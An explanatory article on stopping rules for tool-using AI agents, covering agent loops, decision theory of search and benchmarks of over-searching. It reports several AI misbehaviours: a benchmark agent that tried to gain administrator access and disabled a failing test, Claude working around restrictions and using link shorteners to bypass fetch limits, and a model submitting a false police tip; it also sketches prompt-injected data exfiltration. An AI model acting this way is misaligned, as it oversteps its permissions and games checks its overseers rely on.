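# When tool-using AI agents should stop searching

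## What it means for a tool-using agent to search and to stop

A language model on its own can only produce text. It becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as a search engine, a database, a file system or a web browser, and feeds the results back to it until the task ends. After each result, the agent must choose whether to search further, answer from what it has, or report that it cannot finish the task.

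An agent that stops too early returns a wrong answer, or none, when one more query would have settled the question. An agent that stops too late spends time and money on queries that no longer help. It may also do damage, because an agent that has exhausted the sources it is allowed to use sometimes tries to get into ones it isn't.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows, and other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the user's request, general instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for something outside the model, such as a list of the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt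 and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call. The record of every action and result in the run, in order, is called its trajectory.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude models, describes a short run in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the program file and the test file. On its third turn it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth it reports the fix in a sentence and requests no tool, so the run ends. GitHub's example for its own command-line agent involves only reading: the model searches the code, opens some files, opens more files for context, and answers. The loop does not fix the number of reading turns at two, so the model could have answered after the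 first or continued to a tenth.

In both examples, the agent stops when the model makes no further request. Some designs instead require the model to stop explicitly by calling a "finish" or "task complete" tool.

The model makes each decision from the history in its prompt, which must fit within a size limit called the context window. Bolin notes that an agent could fill the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn of conversation. Harnesses make room by replacing older material with a summary, but Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary. A long search can therefore cause the agent to lose information it needs to end the search properly, such as a user's early request not to contact anybody.

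### The supplier's price

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent for the current price of a particular valve from a particular supplier. The agent has a web search tool, a browser that can fill in forms, and access to the company's purchasing files. Its first search finds the supplier's own price list, which is fourteen months old and gives a price of €42 per valve. The agent searches for a newer list and gets a page about another firm's pumps. It rewords the query and gets a page about garden irrigation. The search tool has broken, but it returns irrelevant text instead of an error message. The supplier's website also has a "request a quote" form, which asks for a name, company, email address and quantity, and sends them to the sales staff.

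Silent failures like this one are a known problem. A search index can go stale, or the software that selects results can drift off topic, and the agent still receives text. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) reproduced this condition in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave agents questions to answer from a small collection of paragraphs and, in the failing runs, replaced the search results with paragraphs that belonged to other questions. In some runs the source stayed broken throughout, and in others it recovered after one, two or three bad results. An agent cannot be sure during a run which kind it is in.

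### How a run ends, and who ends it

The supplier task can end in four ways.

| Ending | What the user receives | In the supplier case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | A result, with or without a caveat | €42, with the date of the list |
| Abstention | A statement that the agent can support no answer | No current price found |
| Handoff | The task back, with a report of what blocks it | The old price, a note that search returns unrelated pages, and a question about the quote form |
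| Exhaustion | Whatever the harness saved when the budget ran out | A limit error after the thirtieth search |

Answering, abstaining and handing off can overlap. An answer with a strong enough caveat is close to an abstention, and a closing message that asks the user a question is a small handoff. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included some of these intermediate cases in a benchmark for coding agents. The agent can declare its task complete, declare it complete but unverified, or, in one version of the setup, escalate to a human with a ticket that describes the blocker and the help it needs. If it does none of these, the harness cuts it off after 80 steps.

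The model causes the first three endings, and an outside limit causes the fourth. Strands Agents, another kit for building agents, has separate codes for a model that has finished, a run that someone cancelled, and runs that hit a limit on turns or on tokens, the units of text a model processes. Such a limit is the run's budget. Without one, the loop in Anthropic's kit continues until the model finishes on its own, which can take a long time for an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase".

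A budget stops an agent regardless of its progress. A cap of two turns would have ended the test-fixing run above before the edit, with an error and no final message. Likewise, if the supplier agent's budget ran out in the middle of a search, the manager would get an error, even though the agent had found an old but usable price on its first call.

A harness can also apply a stopping rule based on what the agent has found so far, not only on how much it has spent. Zhang and colleagues tested one that removes every action except answering after the agent has judged five results in a row useless.

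Refusing a single tool call is a much weaker intervention, because the model still decides whether to stop searching. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call, then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### Two opposite errors

Over-searching means making further calls that have no reasonable prospect of improving the result enough to justify the resources they use. Premature stopping means ending the run when a further permitted call would have been worth the resources. Both definitions depend on what the agent could know at the time. A tenth query that happens to turn up the new price list is still over-searching if the first nine gave no reason to expect it. Economists and statisticians have formal ways to value a further search, but this rough comparison is enough to define the two errors.

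Over-persistence is a narrower and more worrying failure, in which the agent continues after its own evidence shows that it cannot make progress alone. Chen and colleagues describe an agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, that had to fix a bug in a Python library whose source folder was read-only and owned by the system's administrator account. By the fifth step, the system had refused the agent's edit, and the agent had looked up the file's owner and failed to change the permissions. That was enough to know that only somebody with higher privileges could help. The agent kept retrying the write, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped when its budget ran out. Anthropic uses the word "persistence" for much the same thing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a model that cannot complete a task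 as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

Chen and colleagues call the fifth step in that run the point of sufficient evidence, the step at which the agent has seen enough to know what to do next. This point usually comes after the first error. When a software package is missing, for instance, the first error message shows only that there is a problem, and the evidence becomes sufficient once an attempt to install or download the package also fails. Other faults in the benchmark go away on a retry, so an agent that escalates at the first error gets those wrong, while one that never escalates gets the permanent faults wrong.

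The researchers could mark this point exactly, since they had planted the faults and written down in advance what would count as proof of each. Nobody has written such criteria for the supplier's price. Two irrelevant pages might mean that the tool is broken or that both queries were badly worded, and reasonable people could put the sufficient-evidence point at the third useless result or the sixth.

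A success score captures none of this. An agent that gives up at the first error and one that uses its whole budget both fail the task, as Chen and colleagues point out, and a score of zero does not show which happened. In the supplier case, a grader who checks only for the correct current price would give the same low score to an agent that sensibly hands off after five useless searches and one that runs fifty. The same grader would give full marks to an agent that sent the quote form without asking, if the supplier replied in time.

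Similar success rates can also hide differences in when agents stop. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under two sets of conditions. In one, the prompt stated a budget of eight actions, kept a running count, and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. In the other, the harness forced an answer after five consecutive useless results. Averaged over working and failing sources, the model got 46.4% of questions right with the stated budget and 47.4% with the forced rule. But the stated budget led the small models to answer at the deadline, wherever it was set. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and made roughly twice as many calls to a failing source, with no gain in success. The forced rule still stopped them at the same point as before.

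The number of steps alone doesn't show whether an agent searched too long, since sixty steps may be right for one task and far too many for another. Running out of steps is also ambiguous, because a tight budget can cut off good work. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 80 steps partly because 98.5% of runs with no fault, or with a fault that cleared, finished within it, so an agent that reached the limit on a blocked task probably didn't just need more steps.

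### Reading and acting

An unnecessary tool call is mostly just waste if it only reads information. A call that changes something can leave a side effect, which is a change neither requested nor needed for the task, and stopping afterwards does not undo it.

Harnesses already use this distinction. Anthropic's kit can run read-only tools in parallel, but it runs tools that modify files one at a time to avoid conflicts. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has four labels with which a provider can indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat with the same input, and whether it reaches an open world of outside parties. A harness might let a read-only tool run without asking and warn the user before running a destructive one. A tool with no labels counts as the worst case on all four.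 But the labels are only hints. A dishonest provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, and the protocol's maintainers advise developers to rely on network controls and sandboxes for real guarantees.

Even an accurate label describes the tool as a whole, but the risk often depends on the particular call. The supplier agent uses the same browser to read the price list and to send the quote form, which is an action. Similarly, an agent can use a command line to list files or to erase them.

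Calls that look like pure reading can also have outside effects. Every query uses some of the answering machine's capacity. One lookup on the supplier's site has a negligible effect, but an agent that retries every second, or a thousand agents doing so at once, can slow the site down for everyone else. Queries also reveal information. If the agent has read the purchasing files and then searches for the supplier's name with "5,000 units" and a deadline, it has disclosed the company's plans to whoever runs the search engine. According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, the danger of a tool for searching email depends on what else is in the session. It is greatest when an agent can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information outside. A stranger's text can then contain instructions to send the private data out.

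Agents have also acted improperly just to read information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and others in which it used link shorteners to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool.

Web forms are the hardest to place, because typing into one changes nothing but submitting it may change a good deal. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip claiming that it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating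 accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic says "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The incident shows that even a careful list of forbidden actions can omit an important one, though it is not a clear case of searching too long, because the model was not looking for a missing fact. The supplier agent faces the same kind of form.

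### Calibrated stopping

A weather forecaster is "calibrated" if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. An agent's search is calibrated if the agent puts in more effort when further search could gain more, and less when it could do more harm. This doesn't imply any particular number of steps.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single useless result is weak evidence that a source will stay useless, since a reworded query may succeed and a broken source may recover. An agent should become more willing to leave a source with each useless result in a row, and should restart the count after a useful one. The supplier agent is right to reword its query after the page about pumps, but by the fifth irrelevant page it should have given up on the search tool, even with a larger budget.

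A call that is very likely to succeed can still be the wrong one to make if it could cause harm. Submitting the quote form is the agent's best way to find the true price, but it would also give the supplier the company's name and order quantity, and start a sales conversation that the manager may have had reasons to put off. A sixth search with a one-in-twenty chance of success might be easier to justify than the form if it costs a fraction of a cent and reveals nothing.

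When the agent should stop also depends on the request. If the manager wanted a rough figure for next year's budget, the dated price list was enough and the later searches were unnecessary. If an order has to go out tomorrow, the agent should hand the task back quickly, with the old price and the form's address. If the manager said at the start that the agent could contact the supplier, it should send the form next, and it stops too soon if it reports failure without doing so.

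## When another look is worth its cost

Looking something up is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does next. Suppose the purchasing manager has to choose today between the valve supplier, whose current price is uncertain, and a rival with a firm quote of €50. From the old price list, the agent estimates that the supplier now charges €45 with probability 0.8 and €55 with probability 0.2. The expected price is €47, so without further information the supplier is the better choice. If the agent could learn the price first, the manager would buy from the supplier at €45 and from the rival otherwise, paying €46 on average (0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 50). Knowing the price is worth €1 per valve, or €100 on an order of a hundred.

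Decision theorists call this amount the value of information, which is the expected outcome of the best decision after looking minus the expected outcome of the best decision now. A lookup that finds the price half the time, and otherwise reveals nothing, is worth €50. If the rival charged €60, even a perfect lookup would be worth nothing, because the supplier would be cheaper in both cases. So an agent can be quite unsure of a fact and still have no reason to check it.

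The value of information is never negative for a decision maker who can ignore it, as long as searching has no other effects. Either condition may fail for a language model, because useless results fill its context window and its queries can reveal the user's plans.

This calculation covers a single look. An agent can usually make many, and each result bears on whether to make the next.

### Enough evidence for a yes or no

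Sometimes the agent only needs to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether its search tool has broken. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives a procedure for such questions. After each observation, the investigator accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other, or takes one more observation, so the number of observations is not fixed in advance.

The choice depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far under hypothesis 1 divided by their probability under hypothesis 0. The investigator sets a lower threshold A and an upper threshold B, and continues while the ratio stays between them. The investigator accepts hypothesis 1 if the ratio reaches B or above, and hypothesis 0 if it reaches A or below. The thresholds depend on the error rates the investigator will tolerate, where α is the chance of wrongly accepting hypothesis 1 and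 β is the chance of wrongly accepting hypothesis 0. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, B is approximately (1 − β)/α and A is approximately β/(1 − α). With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

Suppose a healthy search tool gives a useful result half the time and a degraded one gives a useful result a fifth of the time. Each useless result multiplies the ratio in favor of "degraded" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each useful one multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Six useless results in a row bring the ratio to about 17, and a seventh takes it past the threshold of 19. Most runs include both useful and useless results, and by the standard approximation the test needs an average of about 14 queries if the tool is degraded and 12 if it is healthy. A test with a fixed number of queries would need 28 for the same error rates. A completely dead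 tool is easier to detect because each useless result doubles the ratio, so five in a row are enough.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics puts the saving over a fixed-size test at 50% or more in many cases. But the proof covers only the two hypotheses the investigator wrote down. If the tool actually gives useful results 35% of the time, the ratio barely drifts and the test takes about 20 queries. In some problems, a case between the two hypotheses can take longer than the fixed-size test would have.

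Wald's procedure also takes the error rates as given. It assigns no value to the resources a query uses or to a better answer, so an agent cannot use it to decide whether the question is worth settling.

### The reservation value

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), an economics paper, describes a searcher, Pandora, who must pay a fee to open each of several closed boxes. Each box contains a reward of unknown size, drawn from a distribution she knows. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found, or a fallback if she has found nothing better.

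To decide whether a box is worth opening, compare it with a sure reward of size z. If she already holds z, opening the box gains her something only when its content X turns out larger. The reservation value of the box is the z at which that expected gain exactly equals the fee c:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

If she holds less than z, the box is worth opening, and if she holds more, it isn't.

Suppose an agent has many interchangeable sources, each giving an answer whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each look lowers the agent's final score by 0.02. If its best answer so far has quality z, one more look improves it by (1 − z)²/2 on average. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives z = 0.8, so the agent should keep looking until it finds an answer of at least 0.8. One source in five is that good, so the search takes five looks on average. The accepted answer has an average quality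 of 0.9, and subtracting 0.10 for the five looks leaves an average score of 0.8, which equals the reservation value.

Those five looks are only an average. In about one run in nine (probability 0.8¹⁰), the agent finds nothing good enough in its first ten looks and is still right to continue. Cutting the cost of a look to a quarter only raises the bar to 0.9 and doubles the average number of looks to ten.

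In this example, an agent that can return to earlier answers should stop at 0.8 whether it has three looks left or three hundred. The small models that Zhang and colleagues tested waited for the deadline instead.

When the boxes differ, each has its own reservation value. Weitzman proved that the searcher should open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Each value depends only on that box's fee, delay and possible rewards, so she never has to plan the whole search.

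The resulting order can put a risky option ahead of one that is worth more on its own. Weitzman's example has two research projects that could each cut a firm's costs, of which the firm would use only one. Project alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Project omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The firm should still start with omega, whose reservation value is about 58.0 against 55.8 for alpha, because a success with omega ends the search and a failure leaves alpha available. Starting with omega rather than alpha raises the expected value only from 55.9 to 56.3, however, and if the firm could afford only one project, it should choose alpha. An agent with one call left should likewise choose the more dependable source,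 even if the riskier one would have been the right place to start with more calls available. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) has a similar pair of boxes and gives the intuition that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the risky one first.

If a source yields a fixed reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, then z = R − c/p. So when several places might hold the same thing, the searcher should first check the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost, p/c.

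Weitzman's model assumes that Pandora must open a box before taking it, which fits language models badly because they can answer from memory without checking. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies a searcher who can take a box unopened. Skipping the inspection saves effort but risks a worse result than expected, and the searcher may look in a different order and stop at a different point than in Weitzman's model.

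### Good enough

More than twenty years before Weitzman, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon doubted that people could do such calculations. His 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described a simpler method, which he later named satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level that divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon tried this on two chess positions and found that a player looking for a clearly good move, rather than the best one, could choose after examining fewer than 100 of about 10²⁴ legal lines of play.

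The aspiration level can rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Alternatively, the chooser can keep the level fixed and look for options beyond those already considered. Simon associated this second response with more persistent organisms. After its failed searches, the supplier agent can likewise lower its aspiration level and report the dated price, or keep the level and look for the price another way, such as through the quote form.

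Satisficing and optimal search can be the same thing. Radner, in *Satisficing*, gives the best-known case, in which the options are independent draws from one known distribution, each look costs the same, and the searcher wants the best find minus the total cost. The optimal rule is then an aspiration level, and it equals the reservation value. In the example with uniform quality and a cost of 0.02, a satisficer with its bar at 0.8 acts exactly as Pandora would. Other bars do worse:

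| Bar | Average number of looks | Average quality found | Quality minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

Setting the stopping threshold too high does more harm here than setting it too low. An agent that stops at 0.5 loses 0.09, while one that waits for 0.95 loses more than twice as much, even though its answers look better.

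Radner adds that in some fairly simple and plausible search problems no aspiration level is optimal, even one that the searcher adjusts after every observation. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, allowed that aspirations that adapt to experience might match optimal choice in the long run. He valued satisficing because a chooser could do it with little calculation and incomplete information. Satisficing doesn't make the choice safe, since the first option that meets the aspiration level may still be harmful.

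An appendix to Simon's 1955 paper shows how much a seller must know to set the best acceptance price for a house. The seller must accept or refuse each day's offer before seeing the next. The best price to insist on today equals the expected sale price if the house doesn't sell today and the seller acts optimally afterwards. If offers are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day, the acceptance price is 0.5 on the day before and 0.625 the day before that. It falls as the deadline approaches because the seller can't return to refused offers. An agent that can reuse its earlier results doesn't have this reason to lower its standards. To compute the acceptance prices, the seller needs the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Without that knowledge, Simon suggested, the seller will start high, watch what comes in, and adjust.

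### A source that may be broken

So far we have assumed that each look is independent of the earlier ones. But when the agent keeps querying the same search tool, every useless result is also evidence about how useful the tool is.

Suppose the tool works with probability 0.7 and stays in the same condition for the whole run. If it works, each call gives a useful result half the time, and if it is broken, it never does. A useful result would raise the agent's chance of completing the task by 0.5 and would end the search. A call costs 0.05 in the same units, so the agent would give up five percentage points of success to avoid making one. After n useless results, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the tool works as

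0.7 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.3)

The expected gain from the next call is this probability multiplied by 0.5, the chance of a useful result, and again by 0.5, the amount that result would add.

| Useless results so far | Probability that the tool works | Expected gain from another call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.032 |

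The fourth call is barely worth making and the fifth is not, so the agent should stop after four useless results. Continuing to eight calls would raise its chance of getting a useful result from 66% to 70%. This would add two percentage points to its chance of success, but the extra calls would cost more than six points on average.

The stopping point depends on the price of each call. At 0.01 per call, the agent should stop after the sixth useless result. The effect of the tool's quality is less simple. If a working tool gave useful results only a fifth of the time, the agent would learn less from each failure, but each call would also be less likely to help. The agent would again do best to stop after the fourth useless result, when the tool would still have a 49% chance of working, so it doesn't have to be convinced that a source is broken before it stops.

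### When one step ahead is enough

Both worked examples compare stopping now with making one more call and then stopping. This shortcut ignores calls that aren't worth making on their own but lead to better ones. It is safe if, once another call isn't worth making, no later call would be either, whatever the agent might find by continuing. With the interchangeable sources, the best answer so far never gets worse, so the gain from another call never rises. With the faulty tool, each failure lowers the expected gain from another call, and a success ends the search.

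The shortcut fails when pieces of information are useful only together. Suppose the agent needs both a price list and a discount schedule to work out what the company will pay. Each document costs 0.05 to fetch, and the answer is worth 1. Either document alone is worth nothing, so an agent that looks only one step ahead never fetches the first, even though fetching both would bring a net gain of 0.90.

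Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, where a harness decides how many tools to give an agent before it starts a task. The harness receives a list of tools ranked by relevance and must choose how far down to go. Looking one step ahead, it should add the next tool if the expected increase in task value is at least the tool's cost, converted into value at a fixed rate. If a task succeeds only with all its required tools, that increase is the probability that the next tool completes the set. So even a perfect estimate of the probability that the agent already has enough tools doesn't determine whether to stop. Two agents may each have a 60% chance of having every tool they need, but the next tool might complete the set for one and be irrelevant for the other.

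The researchers therefore trained a stopping policy on the difference between the payoff from stopping and the best payoff available anywhere further down the list. On a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks, the policy cut the number of information-reading tools the agent received from 7 to 4.4, and the agent succeeded about as often. The policy's advantage was clearest when tools differed in cost and cost was weighted heavily. When cost was weighted less, a well-tuned threshold on relevance per unit of cost was competitive.

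### When to check everything

For some tasks the agent should keep going until nothing is left to search. Suppose a company asks whether any of its 200 contracts contains a clause that lets the other side cancel after a takeover. There is a 50% chance that exactly one does, and otherwise none do. Each contract is equally likely to be the one, and the agent never overlooks the clause. The chance of finding it in the first contract is 0.25%. After the agent has read 190 contracts without finding it, the chance that the clause exists has dropped to just under 5%. But only ten contracts remain, so the chance of finding it in the next one has risen to 0.48%.

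If missing the clause would cost €100,000 and reading a contract costs €1, the first reading has an expected benefit of €250 and the 191st one of €476, so the agent should read all 200. If a missed clause would cost only €100, it should not start. In a search like this, a long run of empty results gives no reason to stop, because each contract is a new place to look. Four in a row were enough with the faulty tool because the agent was repeating a query to a tool that wasn't working.

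Audits often have this structure, and some of them need to be complete. A certificate that every account balances is worth little if the agent has checked only 95% of them. Exhaustive search also makes sense only if the looks use few resources and do no harm. Reading files that the company has already shared with the agent meets both conditions, but writing to 200 counterparties to ask about the clause would not be harmless, even if it used no more resources.

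### The best of many noisy results

In the models above, the searcher sees exactly how good each find is. An agent usually has only an estimate. When it picks the highest of many estimates, that estimate tends to be too high, a bias decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

Suppose an agent measures ten options that all have a true quality of 0.5, and its measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest reading will average 0.65. With a hundred options, it will average 0.75. The agent seems to be finding better options as it searches, even though they are all equally good.

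If the options really differ, searching helps, but less than it appears to. If their true qualities vary around 0.5 as much as the errors do, then on average half of any option's apparent advantage over 0.5 is real. The best-looking of ten options appears to have a quality of 0.72 but has 0.61, and the best-looking of a hundred appears to have 0.85 but has 0.68. Searching ten times as many options therefore raises the true quality of the chosen one by 0.07 and the overestimate from 0.11 to 0.18.

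An agent should therefore pull each estimate toward the average before comparing it with its bar. In this example, a reading of 0.8 implies an expected quality of 0.65, so an agent that applies a bar of 0.8 to its raw readings will stop too soon and report too much confidence. The curse also affects low numbers. If the supplier agent collects twenty prices for the valve and reports the lowest, that price is more likely than average to be out of date or to belong to a smaller valve. Rechecking the page it came from may then be more useful than reading a twenty-first page.

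### What the agent does not know

Weitzman's searcher knows the distribution of rewards in every box. An agent with a new tool doesn't know how often it gives useful results, so it would have to guess numbers like the 0.7 and the one-half in the worked example. It may learn them as it searches, which complicates the theory. When opening one box also reveals something about the others, Weitzman thought it plausible that the searcher should favor the more informative boxes, but found it hard to turn this into a simple rule. But *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules.

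Another approach doesn't use probabilities. In *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look*, Malladi (2025) considers a searcher who knows only that similar items have similar quality and who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. Her best strategy is to plan the whole remaining search as if she had to commit to it, carry out the first step, and then plan again. She stops when the unexplored items are too similar to those she has seen, or when too many of them are so different that she could search hard and still miss the best. A searcher who planned only one step ahead would stop sooner.

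Costs are uncertain as well. If they vary independently of everything else, Pandora's rule still works with the average cost. Expressing them in the same units as the benefit is harder. A developer can look up the price of a call, but not the price of making the user wait or of filling up the context window. Simon argued that organisms generally don't know all these amounts. If they were known, he pointed out, one could define an optimal degree of persistence and say whether a more persistent organism was more rational than a less persistent one. Working out how long to search also takes effort. Radner observed that if one tries to optimize that effort too, the same problem recurs a level up, until at some level it is no longer useful to assume that anyone is optimizing.

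The models also assume that a look affects only the searcher. In a footnote, Weitzman allowed for the possibility that opening a box may cause a catastrophic accident that wipes out all rewards and ends the search. With a 1% chance of such an accident per look, the reservation value in the uniform example falls from 0.80 to about 0.76. The better the answer an agent already has, the more it would lose in an accident. Even this version leaves out harm to other people, such as a slower website for the supplier's customers, unless someone assigns that harm a value.

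## How often agents search too much or stop too soon

Whether another search is worthwhile depends on what the agent could expect from it, which a trajectory doesn't record. Researchers instead measure whether accuracy rises when they allow more searches, whether each search finds a document the agent hadn't seen, or whether the agent checked the relevant facts before acting. Most of these measures rely on hindsight, so they count some sensible searches as wasted. Even so, they show that searching too much and stopping too soon are both common, and that they tend to occur in different kinds of task.

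### Questions that have no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverSearchQA, a benchmark that tests whether models can detect when searching is pointless. Half of its 1,188 questions are unanswerable. Some ask about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The other half are answerable questions of similar length and wording. The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which here includes asking for clarification.

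Nine models attempted the questions with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia, which they could use up to ten times per question. With search, they got 68.8% of the answerable questions right on average, up from 55.5%, and every model gained at least ten percentage points. But they abstained on only 47.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 53.6%. (The paper gives the earlier figure as 54.7%, and reports the two changes in relative terms, as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss.) Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point. Search therefore did most models little harm on unanswerable questions. The larger problem is that models failed to abstain on about half of these questions even without search.

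Abstention varied greatly with what the search returned. When all the relevant documents seemed to support some answer, models abstained on only 16–20% of unanswerable questions. When all of them indicated no answer, models abstained on 89–99%. Documents indicating no answer made up only 13–22% of the results, since people mostly write about what they know. These figures don't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, because a question may be easier to recognize as unanswerable if every page about it says so. When Xie and colleagues added ten documents indicating no answer to the collection for each question, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search tool ranked them too low.

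Changing the instructions worked better. Abstention rose from about 50% to between 60% and 63% when prompts told models that they could abstain, showed them examples, or asked them to judge first whether the question had an answer. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points.

### Measuring the excess

Xie and colleagues counted unnecessary searches by taking the questions that each model got right, cutting off its searches at every possible point, and making it answer with what it had. The models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%, or about one extra search for every four questions. Some of the extra searches were probably reasonable, since a model that is unsure of a correct guess may have good reason to check it.

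The researchers' main measure, Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), is the total cost of a set of responses divided by the number of correct ones:

TPC = sum of (g + 0.25x + 500s) over all questions / number of correct responses

Here g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads, including search results, and s is the number of searches. Correct abstentions count as correct responses.

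Suppose a model answers ten questions from memory, reading 100 tokens and writing 200 for each. Each question counts as 100/4 + 200 = 225 tokens, so if the model gets five right, its TPC is 2,250/5 = 450. If it instead searches once per question, reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300, each question counts as 2,000/4 + 300 + 500 for the search, or 1,300 tokens. If it then gets seven right, its TPC is 13,000/7, or about 1,857.

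The TPC has quadrupled, but the searches may still have been worthwhile. They produced two more correct answers and used 5,375 tokens for each. Whether that is too many depends on the value of a correct answer. Because TPC is an average, it doesn't measure the gain from the next search, which is what the decision to search depends on.

The weight of 500 tokens per search also looks too low. Xie and colleagues cite prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, so one search would cost as much as about 8,300 tokens. With that weight, the TPC in the example rises to about 13,000, but each additional correct answer still costs less than three cents.

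### Reasoning, poor sources and long conversations

When Xie and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, its TPC rose from 517 to 1,492 without a clear improvement in results. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and its abstention rate fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, but with about 600 questions of each type, these differences could be due to chance. Much of the increase in TPC may have come from the reasoning itself rather than from extra searching, since TPC counts all the text a model writes. The highest TPC was 38,900, for a version of o4-mini made for long research tasks. This was 221 times the TPC of GPT-4o-mini, a simpler OpenAI model, without search.

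Poor sources had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the average TPC of six models rose from 733 to 2,607, an increase they attribute to extra searches. Accuracy fell by only about a point, and abstention hardly changed. With a live web search, models were slightly more accurate than with Wikipedia but abstained less often, perhaps because the web contains something resembling an answer to almost any question.

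Earlier questions in a conversation also affected the model's behavior. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that ended in the same test questions. It became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, but abstained about as often as before, or slightly more, after a series of unanswerable ones. In both cases, the cost per correct response rose as the conversation got longer.

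### When the model already knows

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones make similar errors, such as using a tool for something they could do from their own knowledge. *SMART* (Qian et al., 2025), an early paper on the problem, called this "tool overuse."

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) breaks the decision whether to call a tool into need, utility and affordability. A model needs a tool if it can't do the task well enough alone. The tool's utility is the change in quality it brings, which may be negative. A call is affordable if the gain justifies the cost and, when calls are limited, no other task would benefit more. Need doesn't guarantee utility, since a search may find nothing helpful.

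The researchers asked seven models to describe 500 entities that had come up in real chats, and had another language model score the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. Each model did the task without search, with compulsory search, and with the choice of whether to search. The last column below shows the result if each model had chosen correctly for every entity, judged in hindsight. Percentages are the share of entities for which the model searched.

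| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

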